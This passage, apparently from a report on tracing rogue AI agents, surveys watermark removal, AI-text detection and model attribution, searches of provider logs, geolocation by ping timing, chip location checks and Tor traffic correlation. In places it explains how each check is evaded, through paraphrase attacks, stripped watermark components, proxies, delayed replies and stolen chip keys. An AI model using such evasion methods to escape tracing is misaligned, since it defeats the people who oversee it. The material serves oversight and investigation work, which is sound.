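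OpenAI reports better results for its own system, which it says detects about 80% of 200-token passages with a target false positive rate of 1% (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The detection rate falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. The two tests used different models, texts and detectors, so they don't show which watermark is stronger.

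The green-list formula helps explain why moderate editing weakens detection so much. Whether a token counts as green depends on the token and on what comes before it, so changing one token can spoil the test for that token and for one or more tokens after it. Suppose an editor replaces a random quarter of the tokens in the earlier 200-token example. If each split depends on one preceding token, 0.75², or 56%, of the tests remain intact, and z drops from 4.2 to about 2.4. If each split depends on four preceding tokens, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, remain intact, and z drops to about 1.0, which roughly one in six unmarked texts would reach. OpenAI's watermark may work differently, but any scheme that uses the preceding words has this weakness.

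Rewording the whole text with a second model weakens the signal further, and translation removes it, according to the studies that Nemecek and colleagues review. More text can make up for rewording, because z grows with the square root of the length. If rewording halves the signal, four times as much text restores the score. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up to their original paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked people to paraphrase marked text thoroughly and could still detect the watermark after 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. An agent that publishes long articles is therefore much easier to detect than one that sends short messages, even if somebody rewords its output.

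### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can be strong, by which they mean that nobody with limited computing power could remove it without noticeably lowering the text's quality. They make two assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good a response to the prompt.
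- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from one good response to almost any other.

Such an attacker changes the text repeatedly, rejecting any change that lowers its quality. After enough steps, the text is close to a random pick from all the good responses and has little to do with the original. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small fraction of good responses, or it would also flag many that people wrote. It will therefore probably miss the final text. This argument applies to any key and any watermark design.

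The attacker's tools can be weaker than the watermarked model, because judging a response is easier than writing one. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expect their assumptions to become more realistic as AI improves. But a rogue agent would need an unwatermarked model to reword its messages, because the same watermarked model would mark the new versions too.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada et al., 2025) challenges both assumptions. Every text in the study still showed traces of the original after hundreds of edits, so the edits did not produce a random good response in any practical time. The best automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but in only 10% did people also find that the text had kept its quality. These experiments show that the attack was slow and unreliable in 2025, but they don't refute the theorem,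 and today's models are probably better judges of quality.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, accept the theorem that strong watermarks are impossible against an attacker who adapts. They propose that companies certify how well a detector performs before release and recalibrate it afterwards, without claiming that it withstands every attack. This is a sensible standard for tracing too. A watermark can expose an agent that doesn't try to remove it, and an agent that has slipped out of its operator's control may have no reason to try. But watermarks are poor protection against a determined operator, so the absence of one should never rule out a model as the source.

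### Open-weight models

All the schemes above act when the software draws a token and leave the weights unchanged. Google distributes SynthID-Text as a "logits processor", a separate component that adjusts the model's scores before the draw. A company that runs its own model can keep this component on at all times, but someone who downloads the weights also chooses the software and can leave it out. This is a problem for tracing because the agents that depend on no AI company are the ones running open weights.

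Researchers have tried to put the watermark in the model's weights, so that the model produces marked text whatever software runs it. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained models on watermarked text until they reproduced the pattern, and detectors recognised the output well. But the models lost the pattern after further training on ordinary text, which many people do to adapt an open-weight model.

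Cryptographers have made more durable changes to the weights. They proved that an attacker cannot remove such a watermark without degrading the text, provided the attacker doesn't know enough about high-quality text to train a comparable model from scratch. They tested this on two of Meta's older models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Their strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only when the text's quality score fell to zero out of 100. Those models are tiny and weak by current standards, and an attacker today can download a different model, which is easier than training one.

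A watermark can also spread by accident, because a model trained on another model's watermarked output can inherit a detectable trace of it. The trace could help show that a developer built an open-weight model from a commercial model's responses. It could also mislead investigators, since text from the open-weight model might trigger the commercial company's detector even though the company never handled the request.

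Even a watermark that nobody could remove would appear only in text from models released with it. Millions of people already have copies of earlier weights that carry no watermark, and developers cannot recall those copies.

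## Recognising AI text and identifying the model behind it

Much AI text carries no watermark, or carries one that only the company with the key can test. Investigators can still look for patterns in the text that are typical of language models, and the best detectors now recognise these very well. But millions of people use the same models for ordinary purposes, so knowing that an AI wrote a text does little to narrow the search for a machine. The search narrows more if investigators can identify the model, and more still if the company running it finds the passage in its logs.

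### How detectors work

The earliest detectors relied on token probabilities. Text from one model tends to consist of tokens that other models also give high probabilities, while people choose unlikely words more often. A detector can therefore run a text through its own model, average the tokens' log probabilities and flag the text if the average is high.

DetectGPT, from 2023, makes many small changes to a text and checks how they affect its probability under a language model. AI text tends to lie near a peak in probability, so most changes make it less likely, while changes to human text have no consistent effect. Binoculars, from 2024, accounts for subjects that call for unusual words. It measures how unlikely the text is under one model, then divides this by how unlikely that model's predictions are under a second, closely related model. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so a low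 ratio still points to AI.

These tests need no training examples, but they work best with access to the model that wrote the text. DetectGPT also did badly on text from larger models. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set DetectGPT to flag 1% of human answers. It caught 75% of answers from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, 30% from a model with 13 billion, and 1% from GPT-3.5, which is no better than guessing.

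To build a classifier, a developer collects texts from people and from models and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The network can use any regularity it finds, but the developer has to keep adding text from new models. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors of this kind.

By 2026, general-purpose models could do the same job without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a document and a prompt asking for observations and a verdict. On 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none.

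One of the paper's authors works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, so the test isn't fully independent. The models' training data may also have included some of the public datasets, though accuracy on 200 newer stories was at most 3.4% lower. Even a perfect score on 9,687 texts is consistent with an actual false positive rate of about 1 in 3,200.

### Where false alarms are more common

Detectors do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, although some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested freely available detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4% of human passages. Detectors that the study trained on Kazakh were good at ranking texts by how likely they were to be AI-written, but at their default settings they still flagged between 7% and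 10% of human passages.

The false positive rate also depends on what counts as AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, so almost any flag would be a mistake. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI". False positive rates were much higher when the study also counted the label "mixed", and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the study also accepted less confident verdicts. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) likewise found high false positive rates for Pangram under some definitions of AI-generated text.

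Vendors' figures need the same caution. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists their advertised results, including GPTZero's claim of 99.76% accuracy and a 0.08% false positive rate across four kinds of commercial text. Those figures may well be right for those four kinds, but an investigator can't rely on them for other text, such as a ransom note in Kazakh.

### The limit on a single text, and the reply

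A theoretical argument from 2023 suggested that detection would eventually fail. It uses two quantities:

- AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.
- TV, the total variation distance, measures how much two sources of text differ. For any set of texts, one can compare the probability that a text from each source belongs to the set. TV is the largest possible gap between these probabilities. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

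Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that even the best possible detector obeys

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

By the definition of TV, the share of AI texts that a detector flags (its detection rate) can exceed the share of human texts it flags (its false positive rate) by at most TV. Averaging this limit on the detection rate over all false positive rates gives the formula. If TV is 0.1, AUROC is at most 0.595, barely better than guessing. If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.875.

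Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV could shrink as models became better at imitating people. That doesn't seem to have made detecting undisguised text impractical. A detector that catches 97% of AI texts while flagging 0.01% of human ones is possible only if TV is at least about 0.97 for that collection. But when Sadasivan and colleagues disguised AI passages by having a second model repeatedly reword them, the AUROC of detectors like DetectGPT fell from 0.965 to 0.252, meaning they usually rated an AI passage as more human than a human one. Those detectors are now obsolete, but the bound applies to their successors too.

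Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic when many texts come from one source. Their example is a social media account that either a person or a bot runs. Small differences between individual posts add up, and as long as TV isn't exactly zero, enough posts will reveal which it is. The number they need grows in proportion to

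(1 ÷ TV²) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − target AUROC))

so halving TV quadruples the number of texts. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but it is easy to see the effect with a poor detector that flags 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts. On one post it is nearly useless. After 100 posts, an investigator would expect about 60 flags from a bot and 40 from a person, and a count of 50 is two standard deviations from either. After 400 posts, the halfway point is four standard deviations from either.

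An investigator following one active agent is usually better placed than someone with a single threatening email, because the agent keeps producing text under the same account or name. The simple calculation assumes that the posts are independent, but posts on one subject often repeat each other. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to posts that depend on each other. The calculation also compares the bot with people in general, while the real alternative is one particular person. If the detector is wrong about that person's style, collecting more posts, even 400, will only repeat the error.

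### Searching the whole web

If investigators don't yet have an account to follow and run a detector over the whole web, most of the pages it flags are likely to be false leads. Suppose the detector has a very good false positive rate of one in 10,000 and checks a billion pages, nearly all written by people. It will wrongly flag about 100,000 of them. If a rogue agent wrote 100 of the pages and the detector finds 97, only about one flagged page in 1,000 is the agent's.

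The assumption that people wrote nearly all of the pages is also out of date. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They corrected the detectors' results for false positives and false negatives, using pages from before 2022 to estimate the false positives. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that an AI had written or edited, and that this share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

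Even a perfect detector, with no false positives, would return about 240 million of a billion such pages. Nearly all would be shop descriptions, blog posts and other legitimate uses of AI. Better detectors can't fix this, because they find every user of AI and the investigator is looking for one agent. The share of AI-written pages is highest, at 27.5%, on the least connected sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals. An agent's posts on an obscure site would therefore be among many other AI-written pages.

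An AI-text detector is more useful once other evidence has narrowed the search to a few candidates. If a company suspects that one of ten new customers is an agent posing as a person, it has good reason to look first at a customer with a few flagged messages. Searching for a distinctive name or phrase works much better than a detector for finding an agent on the open web, and volunteers traced agents across websites this way in 2026.

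### Naming the model

Desai and colleagues also asked leading models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. To justify their answers, the models cited habits such as Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, or the spaces that Claude puts around dashes. The texts came from plain requests, so the result doesn't show how well models can identify the source when an operator asks for a different style.

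For the other eight companies, Fable was right only 35% of the time. Fable and two other strong models attributed at least 89% of texts from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that the developers trained their models on Claude's responses. Such a mistake would lead investigators to the wrong company, as an inherited watermark would.

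Even Fable, the best model in the test, could rarely identify the exact version that wrote a text. It did so for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, and tended to name an older model from the same company instead. This matters less if the model that wrote the text is closed, since the company can search the logs of all its versions.

Investigators who can talk to the agent can also use model fingerprinting. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint as a signature that comes from a model's own characteristics, whereas a developer normally adds a watermark on purpose. Investigators send the same chosen questions to the agent and to known models, then compare the replies. With many replies, the comparison becomes statistical. If one model picks the number seven in 40% of its replies and another in 20%, 100 replies are usually enough to tell them apart. Two 2024 studies cited in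 *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) identified the model family with 72% and 95% accuracy, using as few as eight exchanges.

Those figures may not hold for new models. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a fingerprint based on the number of tokens that a service reports for each prompt. It worked perfectly during development, but on new cases it gave a usable measurement for only half of the pairs, and among those it recognised only half of the true matches. The agent program can also change the replies by adding its own instructions or passing questions to several models.

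Fingerprinting is more reliable with direct access to the weights, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). Police who have seized a disk could compare the weights on it with published models. By then they have already found a machine, but they could learn whether the weights were downloaded publicly or stolen, and so whether other copies matter.

The writing may also identify a person. Given only the text of a recent Reddit comment, Fable named the account that posted it 31% of the time. Across the public texts in the study, its answers were right 87% of the time when it gave them a confidence of at least 25%. An operator who writes an agent's instructions by hand might be identified in the same way, although the study did not include such instructions. The method depends on how much of the person's writing was in the model's training data, so it fails for people who have published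 little.

### Inferring the type of processor

A model's replies contain faint traces of the hardware that produced them. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by rounding to whole numbers. Adding 100.4 and 0.4 gives 101 after rounding, and adding 0.5 then gives 102. But adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 1, and adding 100.4 then gives 101. Different processors and software order their calculations differently, which slightly changes the probabilities of possible next tokens. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the change can decide which one the model writes.

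Zhang and colleagues tried to recognise these differences when they knew the model and could see its output probabilities. Using 256 requests, they identified the right combination of processor type, number format and software from 18 possibilities 83.9% of the time. In their tests on image models, they could not distinguish some similar processors. When they didn't know the language model, they tried only the easier task of recognising the number format, and were right between 23% and 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

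In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) used only text replies, without token probabilities. They chose prompts for which the possible next tokens are almost equally likely, such as yes-or-no questions, and tested three small models on three types of Nvidia processor. When the model always wrote its most likely token, they identified the processor every time, and as few as 113 prompts were enough for all the components they tested. When the software picked tokens with some randomness, as chat services commonly do, accuracy fell to between 58% and 78%, even with 50 replies to each prompt, compared with 33% for guessing.

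To use the method, investigators must know the model and its hidden instructions, get it to answer a long series of odd questions, and have reference machines for comparison. Most investigators would not meet all these requirements. Wimbauer and colleagues say that building the references is infeasible for the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The method is more realistic for an open-weight model behind a public chatbot than for an agent that doesn't respond to messages from strangers.

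If the method works, it would reveal only the type of processor, and there may be many thousands of that type, so it could not pick out one server among identical ones. It could still help to check a suspicion, for instance if a seized server has a different type of processor from the one the replies point to. All three processors in the 2026 study are datacentre models, so the study doesn't show whether the method can tell a datacentre from a home computer.

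### Searching a company's logs

The most direct way to trace a text to a machine is through the AI company whose model generated it. If the company has stored its models' replies, it can search them for the passage. The matching record can include the account, time and IP address of the request. That address belongs to the agent program's host or to a proxy in front of it, so the trace can continue from there to a server.

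Krishna and colleagues tested this kind of search as a way of detecting AI text. It found every exact copy. Because rewording keeps much of a passage's content, the search also matched 97% of reworded passages from one collection and 80% from another, using a database of 15 million outputs and a false positive rate of 1%. It needed about 50 tokens to work well, and with 20 it found fewer than a quarter of the reworded passages. A popular service now produces far more than 15 million replies, so near matches would be more common. But an investigator can compare the stored reply with the suspicious text and check that the reply came first, which makes a long exact match much stronger evidence than a detector's score.

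US investigators have traced a known exchange to a ChatGPT account. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first publicly known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. An undercover agent was chatting with the administrator of child abuse websites, who described his use of ChatGPT and shared prompts and replies. Investigators used the warrant to request the account behind two of the prompts and their replies, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. The authorities arrested a suspect. It isn't publicly known how OpenAI searched its records or how far back it can search.

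That warrant was narrow because the replies were long and distinctive. Pfefferkorn warns that later warrants might cover everyone who entered a similar prompt. OpenAI (2026) requires government requests to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the account, but doesn't specify in its policy whether a quoted passage is enough. It discloses conversation content only under a warrant or equivalent, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. On a valid US request, it will preserve data for 90 days, which can be extended by another 90. The records may otherwise be gone by the time investigators identify the account, so investigators should request preservation before then.

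Companies can also search on their own initiative. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a wider operation and a group of banned ChatGPT accounts. But a company may have logs that nobody has examined. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that OpenAI expected the review of its own agents' activity to take months, and that outside researchers had uncovered many of the incidents. Searching for a known passage takes much less work than searching for unknown misbehaviour, so an outsider can help the company considerably by supplying the exact text.

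A search of the company's logs for the message fails if the company has deleted the logs or never kept them. The search can also fail if the agent program has assembled the message from several short replies, or if another company's model has translated it. A company abroad may refuse to search, or wait for a formal request between governments while the agent keeps running.

If the agent has its own copy of the weights, any log is on the machine that investigators are trying to find. They may still be able to identify the model from its text and then work out how much memory the host needs. To find the host, they need evidence from the network or from the places where such machines could be.

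## Locating machines by network timing

The time a machine takes to answer a message over the internet puts an upper limit on its distance, because no signal travels faster than light. Investigators who have a machine's IP address can therefore estimate its location without asking its network provider. Some proposals for checking the location of AI chips rely on the same principle.

### From delay to distance

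Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms), or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. In the usual measurement, a ping, a station at a known place sends a short message and times the reply. The signal covers the distance twice, so

greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A round trip of 5 ms puts the machine within 500 km of the station.

Timings from several stations narrow the area where a machine could be. Suppose a machine answers stations in London and Frankfurt in 4 ms each, and a station in Paris in 3.5 ms. It must be within 400 km of London, 400 km of Frankfurt and 350 km of Paris. London and Frankfurt are about 640 km apart, so the 400 km circles around them overlap in a strip around Brussels, about 160 km across at its widest and 480 km long. The Paris timing rules out Amsterdam and Rotterdam, which are inside this strip,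 and shortens it to about 340 km. The remaining area still includes Brussels, Antwerp and Reims.

If the machine is in Brussels, 320 km from London, a perfectly direct reply would take 3.2 ms. Real replies take longer because cables don't run in straight lines and routers add delay. Investigators usually repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time.

A short delay proves that a machine is near, but a long one can have causes other than distance. A reply that takes 50 ms could come from 5,000 km away, or from the next street by a roundabout route. The operator could also delay replies on purpose. This would enlarge the circles and make the measurement less useful, but the machine would still be inside them.

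The distance limit also depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio links and some newer kinds of fibre carry signals at nearly 300 km per ms, so the strict limit for a 5 ms reply is 750 km. Many methods instead use typical delays to estimate a smaller area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that uses each station's past measurements to find the most probable location. This works better for ordinary machines, but an operator with an unusually fast or slow connection can mislead it.

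### Accuracy of delay measurements and IP databases

Gueye and colleagues, who developed the method of overlapping circles in the 2000s, reported a median error below 25 km in western Europe and below 100 km in the United States. In 2011, Wang and colleagues reduced the median error to 690 metres by using web servers with known street addresses as extra reference points. Researchers who repeated that work in 2023 found errors of tens of kilometres. Network delay can therefore often show which region a machine is in, but police would need other evidence to identify the building.

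The stations' recorded locations can be wrong. RIPE Atlas, a large public measuring network, relies on volunteers to report where their devices are. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (2024) found devices thousands of kilometres from their reported positions, and some of these errors lasted for months. An error that large often produces circles that don't overlap, which warns the investigator, but an error of 100 km may shift the estimated position without any such warning.

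Commercial IP databases are quicker to use. Companies such as MaxMind sell tables that match blocks of IP addresses to places, so an investigator can look up an address without contacting the machine. Poese and colleagues compared several databases in 2011 and found them reasonably reliable for countries but not for cities.

Reading too much into such a table can send investigators to the wrong place. MaxMind had given IP addresses that it could place only somewhere in the United States a default position near the country's centre, which fell on a farm in Kansas. The journalist Kashmir Hill reported in 2016 that more than 600 million addresses were mapped to the farm. Police officers and federal agents had visited it for years, looking for fraudsters and missing people. An investigator should treat a database entry as a reason to ask a particular network provider for its records, never as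 a street address.

Both methods fail when a proxy answers in the machine's place, because the database gives the proxy's location and the ping measures the distance to the proxy. If investigators can make the hidden machine reply through the proxy, they can calculate its maximum distance from the proxy. Suppose the proxy answers in 4 ms and the machine behind it in 24 ms. The extra 20 ms means the machine is at most 2,000 km from the proxy, assuming the signals travel by ordinary fibre.

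This works only if the reply is automatic, because a language model takes far too long to answer. If a model needs 300 ms to begin its answer, the formula gives a maximum distance of 30,000 km, which excludes nowhere on Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

### Location checks for AI chips

An ordinary ping doesn't prove who sent the reply, so a proxy can answer it. Many advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that could solve this problem. In a location check, a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server verifies the signature, which only that chip could have made, and converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

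Because the number is random, the chip can't prepare its reply in advance. A proxy without the key can only pass the messages along, which adds delay and makes the chip look further away. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If its signed reply arrives fast enough, the chip can't be much further away than that.

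Network timing proves where a chip is only if the owner cooperates. Someone with a smuggled chip can disconnect it or block the check, and the authorities will then know that the chip is missing but not where it is. The check is therefore good for clearing honest owners, which leaves fewer chips to search for by other means.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the method's effectiveness as high. They estimate that the chip's built-in software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that a network of landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its precision as relatively low. The ratings are compatible because export officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in, whereas police looking for one server need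 to know which building it is in.

Network timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius is larger than Luxembourg, though it may contain only a few datacentres that could hold the chip. A landmark server very close to the chip could give a more accurate location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also suggests letting the chip measure its own distance from a landmark, so that it could prove it was in a permitted area without revealing where.

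### Trials and Nvidia's location software

There is little public evidence that such checks work. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but "rudimentary" prototype on Nvidia's H100 processors. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the AI chips in its own datacentres for security. Neither example tests the method against an owner who is trying to defeat it. Google also controls the buildings and the network, which helps its tracking.

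In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional software package for its customers. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their processors for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. It covers more than 100,000 datacentre processors, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement.

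Avellar and Grunewald describe three weaknesses in delay-based checks. An owner can hide a chip's location by slowing its replies. An owner can also make a distant chip look closer by using unusually fast connections, but only if the checker relies on typical internet delays rather than the physical limit. Finally, someone who takes control of a landmark server can falsify the response times. To make evasion harder, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central register of where each chip should be, and many landmark servers near countries with a high risk of smuggling. The checks still could not locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply.

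A thief who extracted a chip's key could put it in another device and have that device answer from the approved location. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticizes a draft of the Chip Security Act for not saying how to verify a location once a chip's protected area had been compromised, or what would happen to users who sent false signals.

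### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location checking for advanced AI chips exported from the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and four House members introduced a companion bill within a week, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026.

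The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). By 9 December the measure was in the House's final version of the defence bill, and Congress was expected to vote within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

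Location checks by ping are only one way to comply with the Chip Security Act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" and accepts periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a company could move chips before an inspection it expected, and that a year is too long. The first objection is strong, and even a surprise visit can fail if the inspectors only look at labels and don't have each server sign a random number, which a dummy server can't do. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers after sending the real servers to China.

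The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would cover chips in export categories 3A090 and 3A001.z, and computers containing them in categories 4A090 and 4A003.z. The final text may differ. These categories include datacentre processors such as the H100 and a few of the fastest gaming cards, but not most consumer hardware. The March text applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it leaves out chips that stay in the United States, and probably those already installed in other countries unless they change hands.

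The industry has given conflicting accounts of feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that trade associations want proof at global scale before anyone deploys the technology at that scale. This is a fair reply to a demand for complete proof, but it doesn't show that the checks would withstand a capable smuggler. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed starting with a government assessment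 of the possible mechanisms, which could help settle the question.

Foreign buyers may also distrust the checks. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The accusation relied on claims by unnamed American experts. A location check doesn't require a remote shutdown feature, but buyers must trust the manufacturer about what else its software can do.

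The main limitation for tracing a rogue agent is that the signed reply doesn't show what the chip is running. A chip in an approved datacentre would pass every check while running stolen weights. Chip operating licences would let an authority disable a chip by not renewing its licence, but they would not identify the model on it either.

Location records could still help once investigators have other evidence. If the model needs at least seven processors with 80 GB of memory each, a register would show which known sites have enough of them. If investigators have traced the model to an IP address, a landmark server's logs might show which chips recently replied from the same network. Neither method would help find an agent running on a gaming computer.

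### Matching traffic at both ends of a relay

Investigators can sometimes follow traffic through proxies or Tor without decrypting it. They use traffic correlation, which matches patterns of packets at both ends of the connection. If a machine sends a burst of 40 packets, waits two seconds and sends 15 more, and a similar pattern leaves the last relay a moment later, the two streams probably belong together. This requires one observer who can see both ends, or several who share records.

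*DeepCorr* (2018) trained a neural network to recognise how Tor changes the timing and size of packets. Using about 900 packets (roughly 900 kilobytes) from each connection, the network matched 96% of connections correctly. The best earlier method matched 4% with the same amount of data.

Even a small error rate causes trouble when an observer has to compare many connections. If one connection enters Tor and 10,000 leave it at the same time, a false positive rate of one in 1,000 produces about ten false matches. *Early-MFC* (2025), which proposes a newer method, describes how the DeepCoFFEA system deals with this by dividing the traffic into short windows, comparing each window separately and combining the results by vote.

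If an observer votes across five independent windows, requiring a match in at least four, and a true pair matches in 95% of windows and an unrelated pair in 5%, the observer will recognise about 98% of true pairs and wrongly accept about one unrelated pair in 33,000. Real windows are not fully independent, because two people downloading the same file can produce similar traffic throughout. DeepCoFFEA reports finding 93% of true pairs at a setting with few false matches, compared with at most 13% for earlier methods.

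These results come from collected traffic samples that the researchers knew included both ends of each connection. Police usually see only a small part of the Tor network. A better matching program doesn't help if nobody recorded the right relay at the right time.

Police have nevertheless used related methods against onion services, which are websites and other services that people can reach only through Tor, which hides their IP addresses. A 2016 US court order confirmed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had collected a suspect's IP address while studying Tor, and that investigators had subpoenaed it. The suspect had helped run Silk Road 2.0, an online drug market. In 2014 the Tor Project had discovered a group of relays that were marking traffic to link users to onion services, and it believed that Carnegie Mellon researchers had run them.

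A German case is closer to ordinary timing analysis. The broadcaster NDR reported in 2024 that federal police had used timing to identify an administrator of Boystown, a child abuse site that police closed in 2021. The police found the relay through which the man's chat program entered Tor and had the network provider Telefónica check which of its customers were connecting to that relay. The Tor Project replied that he appeared to have used an outdated program that lacked later protections.

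Both cases involved people who stayed online for long periods, which gave investigators repeated chances to observe them. A rogue agent that answers messages around the clock through the same onion service would give them similar chances, but one that connected for a few minutes from changing machines would be much harder to follow. If the agent program and the model run on different hosts, correlating traffic at the public end would lead only to the agent program.

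### Recognising encrypted chatbot traffic

The connection between an agent program and its model can also have a recognisable pattern. Many AI services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but a network provider can still see the size and timing of the packets.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft used these patterns to work out what people were asking 28 popular models. They trained classifiers to pick out conversations on a chosen topic, such as money laundering, from encrypted traffic on other subjects. The classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they find with the share of their alarms that are right.

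A more realistic test had 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For many models, McDonald and Bar Or could set the classifier so that every conversation it flagged was on the target topic, while it still found between 5% and 20% of the target conversations. An observer using that setting would miss most target conversations but could be fairly confident about the ones flagged.

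Adding random padding to packets, sending tokens in groups and inserting extra packets each reduced the attack's success in tests, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral have since added random text to streamed replies to disguise their length. Classifiers trained on the old traffic would therefore need retraining, and might still do worse.

Whisper Leak assumes that the observer already knows which traffic belongs to an AI service. A network provider looking for a hidden model host doesn't know this and has to search all its customers' traffic. It could look for machines that send small packets at the steady pace of a model generating text, perhaps 30 a second. McDonald and Bar Or did not test this method, so their accuracy figures don't measure how well it would work.

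A good classifier would still produce many false leads, as an AI-text detector would if run over the whole web. It would also correctly flag hobbyists who run a model at home and use it from their phones, and businesses that offer chatbots. The provider would miss any host where the agent program and the model share one machine, because their messages never cross the network. Even when the messages do cross the network, an agent doesn't need streamed replies, since no person is waiting to read them, and a reply sent all at once has no token-by-token timing pattern.

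Traffic patterns are more likely to help when investigators have already found the agent program's host. The host's network provider can see which addresses it contacts, when, and how much data it exchanges with each. If one of those addresses belongs to a commercial AI company, investigators can ask the company to identify the account. If an unknown server regularly receives long messages and returns shorter ones after a pause, it might be running the model. Many other services behave this way, so investigators would still need the server's customer records or access to the machine to confirm it.

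## Finding datacentres through imagery, electricity and customer records

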